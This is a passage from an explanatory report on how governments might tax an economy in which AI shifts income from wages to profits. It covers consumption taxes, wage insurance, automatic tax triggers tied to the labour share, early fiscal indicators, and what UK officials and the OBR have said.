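Korinek and Lockwood sort reforms by when they would be useful. They would start shifting taxes from work to consumption now, adapt consumption taxes to digital and AI services, build up tax offices' ability to administer them, and improve taxes on economic rent. They would leave taxes on AI hardware and on AI systems' own resources until the later stage, when those systems absorb much of the output. Korinek holds an unpaid seat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic. The company would benefit from the delay but had no input into the analysis.

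Shifting taxes from work to spending needn't favour the rich. A government can tax each person's spending, measured as income minus net saving, at rates that rise with the amount spent. Someone who earned £300,000 and saved £200,000 would pay tax on £100,000, while someone who spent all £300,000 would pay a higher rate. In the UK, a point of VAT raises about as much as a point of employer national insurance, so cutting employer national insurance from 15 to 10 per cent would require raising VAT from 20 to about 25 per cent.

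Dynan and colleagues look for policies that would be useful in several of their scenarios, such as modest public purchases of shares and a small, modernised version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for people who lost jobs because of imports. The programme paid for training and, for workers aged 50 and over, covered half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. People who lost their jobs after June 2022 can't claim it.

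This wage insurance supports revenue as well as workers, because claimants have to take a new job and so start paying tax again. Research that Dynan and colleagues cite finds that it substantially raised employment and earnings in the short run. But the old programme excluded people earning more than $50,000 in the new job, so few displaced lawyers would have qualified, and it paid at most $10,000 in total. Covering lawyers would cost much more, since one whose pay fell from $160,000 to $100,000 would receive $30,000 a year at the old replacement rate.

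### Taxes that change automatically

A government can also write its response into law in advance and tie its start to a published figure. Dynan and colleagues suggest starting adjustment assistance when unemployment stays above a set level. Choi and Connell propose a national sales tax on AI use, with a rate set by an independent labour-market body. The rate would rise when AI reduced real wages or caused unemployment, and could become a subsidy when wages grew. They would also equalise existing taxes on labour and capital, the only policy in their comparison that improved welfare both when AI replaced workers and when it helped them.

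Szkróbka et al. (2026) suggest a different threshold. In their model, the government should start taxing AI when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider moving to manual ones. This would be hard to write into law because tax offices can't observe what workers are considering.

A rule based on the labour share could instead raise corporation tax by just enough to replace the lost revenue. On the OBR's tax rates, and with taxable profits at 14 per cent of GDP, the extra rate in percentage points would be

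*extra rate* = 19 × *d* / (14 + *d*)

where *d* is the number of points of GDP that have moved from pay to profit. The 19 is the UK's labour–capital tax gap. A three-point shift would raise the rate from 25 to about 28.4 per cent.

The rule has several weaknesses. In a recession, profits usually fall faster than pay, so the labour share can rise while revenue collapses, and the rule wouldn't change the tax. The labour share could also stay the same while solicitors lost pay and care workers gained it, even though the state would collect less. A rule based on average real wages could miss the same shift. Using several years' data would avoid false alarms but delay the response. Companies could also move profits abroad before an expected tax rise.

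Governments can override automatic rules. The UK, for example, froze income tax thresholds, which by law rise with inflation each year by default. Parliament also cancelled the planned inflation rises in fuel duty every year from 2011 to 2025.

### Which figures would show trouble first

| Figure | Early sign of trouble | Delay before publication |
|---|---|---|
| US tax withheld from pay | Grows more slowly than the economy | One working day |
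| Online job adverts | Fewer junior professional posts | Days or weeks |
| UK payroll records | Falling employment in professional firms, or weak growth in high pay | Two to three weeks |
| HMRC monthly receipts | PAYE below forecast while corporation tax holds up | About three weeks |
| UK labour share | Pay falls as a share of GDP for several quarters | About three months, with later revisions |
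| HMRC figures on personal incomes | Top earners' incomes and tax fall | About two years |

Job adverts would probably change first, but junior staff pay little tax, so a fall in adverts is a poor guide to this year's revenue. Payroll records are more useful because they cover almost all employees and include estimates of high earners' pay. Bonuses make the monthly figures jump between winter and spring, so it is better to compare them with the same months a year earlier.

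Frozen tax thresholds can push up PAYE receipts even when professional pay is weak, so a shortfall against the OBR's forecast, which allows for the freeze, is a better sign of weak pay than the receipts alone. Corporation tax helps to identify the cause, because an ordinary recession reduces both taxes, while a shift from pay to profit reduces only PAYE. The shift would be harder to spot if the profits went abroad. A government that relied on HMRC's detailed figures on high earners would be about two years late, because of the delay in publishing them.

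### What UK ministers and Parliament have said

The Treasury doesn't appear to have published a plan for taxing an economy with less paid work. It has to respond to the OBR's reports on fiscal risks, and it responded to the July 2025 edition that November. The July 2026 edition sets out the scenario in which the wage share halves. It notes that some commentators want higher taxes on consumption or wealth, or new taxes on AI, but doesn't recommend any of these. Progress reports that Liz Kendall, as technology secretary, conceded that "some jobs will go" as businesses adopt AI.

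The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee questioned OBR officials about the report on 21 July 2026. Miles mentioned AI as a possible source of savings in health care. He estimated that debt would stay stable relative to GDP only if UK productivity grew by about 2.2 per cent a year, rather than the 1.4 per cent the OBR assumes, and governments didn't spend all the proceeds.

Tom Josephs, also of the OBR, told the committee that governments since the pandemic had repeatedly planned to cut borrowing to around 2 per cent of GDP within five years, but borrowing had stayed at about 5 per cent. If the current plan also fails, he said, debt will start its unsustainable rise in the 2030s instead of the 2040s. The UK would then have less room to borrow if AI began to reduce its revenue.
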